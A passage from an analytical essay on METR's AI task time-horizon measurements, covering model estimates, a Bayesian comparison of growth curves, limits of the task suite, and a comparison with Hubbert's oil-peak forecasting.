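| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
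| Claude Opus 4.5 | Version 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Version 1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The estimates for Opus 4.5 alone would not have refuted a ceiling of three and a half hours, because both intervals include that value. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval for Opus 4.6 that lies entirely above it. The change of tasks between the two versions of METR's task suite cannot explain this. The largest upward revision for any model that METR re-estimated was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives a little over five hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

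In November 2026 METR published new results with a further set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. A work week of 40 hours is more than ten times the fitted ceiling.

The exponential forecasts were also too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Continuing the 2019 to 2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By March she already considered her forecast much too conservative. A forecast that rejected the plateau and extrapolated the long-run growth rate would still have been too low by a factor of two in under a year.

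### Four shapes that fit equally well

A Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026 shows that the data available then gave little basis for choosing between growth curves. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss modelled the individual task results instead of the horizons calculated from them. He gave each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs but also varies between tasks of the same length. He then tried four curves for how ability changes with release date: a straight line, which makes the horizon grow exponentially; a quadratic and a power law, which can both make it grow faster than that; and an S-curve with a ceiling.

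All four models scored about equally well on an estimate of how well they predict data left out of the fit, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each task length, with the 95% credible interval.

| Shape of ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
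| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic were fitted to the same data, but their intervals for 125 years overlap only a little. Averaging over the shapes would not solve this, because their scores are nearly equal and the prior would therefore determine the weights. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date, but the posterior for that date barely differed from the prior.

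Unlike the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, the one in this analysis limits ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. The slowdown therefore appears as a lengthening doubling time. A horizon of a work week is still below one month, so later measurements have not ruled out this version, though they did rule out a ceiling of three and a half hours.

After a METR researcher objected that data from the earliest models might fit some curve shapes better than others, Moss refitted all four curves with the data back to 2019. Their scores were still close. He says his intervals are too narrow because he treated the times humans take to complete the tasks as exactly known.

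METR itself avoids logistic fits, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A series can also flatten because the instrument cannot measure higher values. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which successes give way to failures, so it needs tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original set would take a person eight hours or more.

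Version 1.1 raised the total to 228 tasks and the number of long ones to 31. For Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. For Opus 4.6, the upper end was higher again, at more than five times the estimate. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

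Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the tasks extend to about 30 hours and that the plot ended with Mythos. They thought going further would be difficult. If METR had stopped there, the published series would have ended near the top of the test's range, and a reader could have mistaken that limit for a limit of AI. The risk is greater with a percentage score, which must level off at 100% however much models improve.

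METR went further in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set.

Replacing tasks also creates a problem, because a growth curve assumes that every point measures the same thing. The estimates for two early GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57% on version 1.1, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models were largely the same. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Such a change could create or hide the slight bend that forecasters use to estimate a ceiling.

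Even within one set of tasks, difficulty for AI models does not rise evenly with the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how the relationship continues beyond the tasks they studied. If difficulty rose steeply there, horizons would grow more slowly even if models improved steadily.

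The growth rate of the time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time too.

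The series also covers only part of what AI models do, so a forecast of the horizon on checkable software tasks does not apply to every kind of work. METR's update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

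### Comparing the two forecasts

Both quantities passed their forecast ceilings, but for different reasons. Hubbert's total came from outside the production data and described the oil that people then expected to be able to extract. It was useful for forecasting a first peak 14 years away, but failed decades later, when a new technology added oil that the estimate had left out. The ceiling for task length was inferred from a slight bend in a handful of noisy readings. It failed within weeks because the data had never determined the ceiling, so no new technology is needed to explain the failure.

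Shale oil and reasoning models can each be described as a second S-curve that starts as the first one slows, and each is easier to identify afterwards. In 2005, American oil production had been falling for most of 35 years. That was far better evidence of a final decline than anything in METR's data, but production later rose again because of shale oil.

Neither case shows that growth will continue. Oil is finite whatever the date of the peak, and an AI task length that has passed one estimated ceiling may level off at another. The AI record also covers less than a year of outcomes, and the models often share methods and hardware, so their results count as one test rather than a separate test for each model. Those results are still evidence against a ceiling of about three and a half hours. The oil record is longer and supports a narrower claim about Hubbert's method, that an outside estimate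 of total production can give a good date for the peak even when the estimate is too low.
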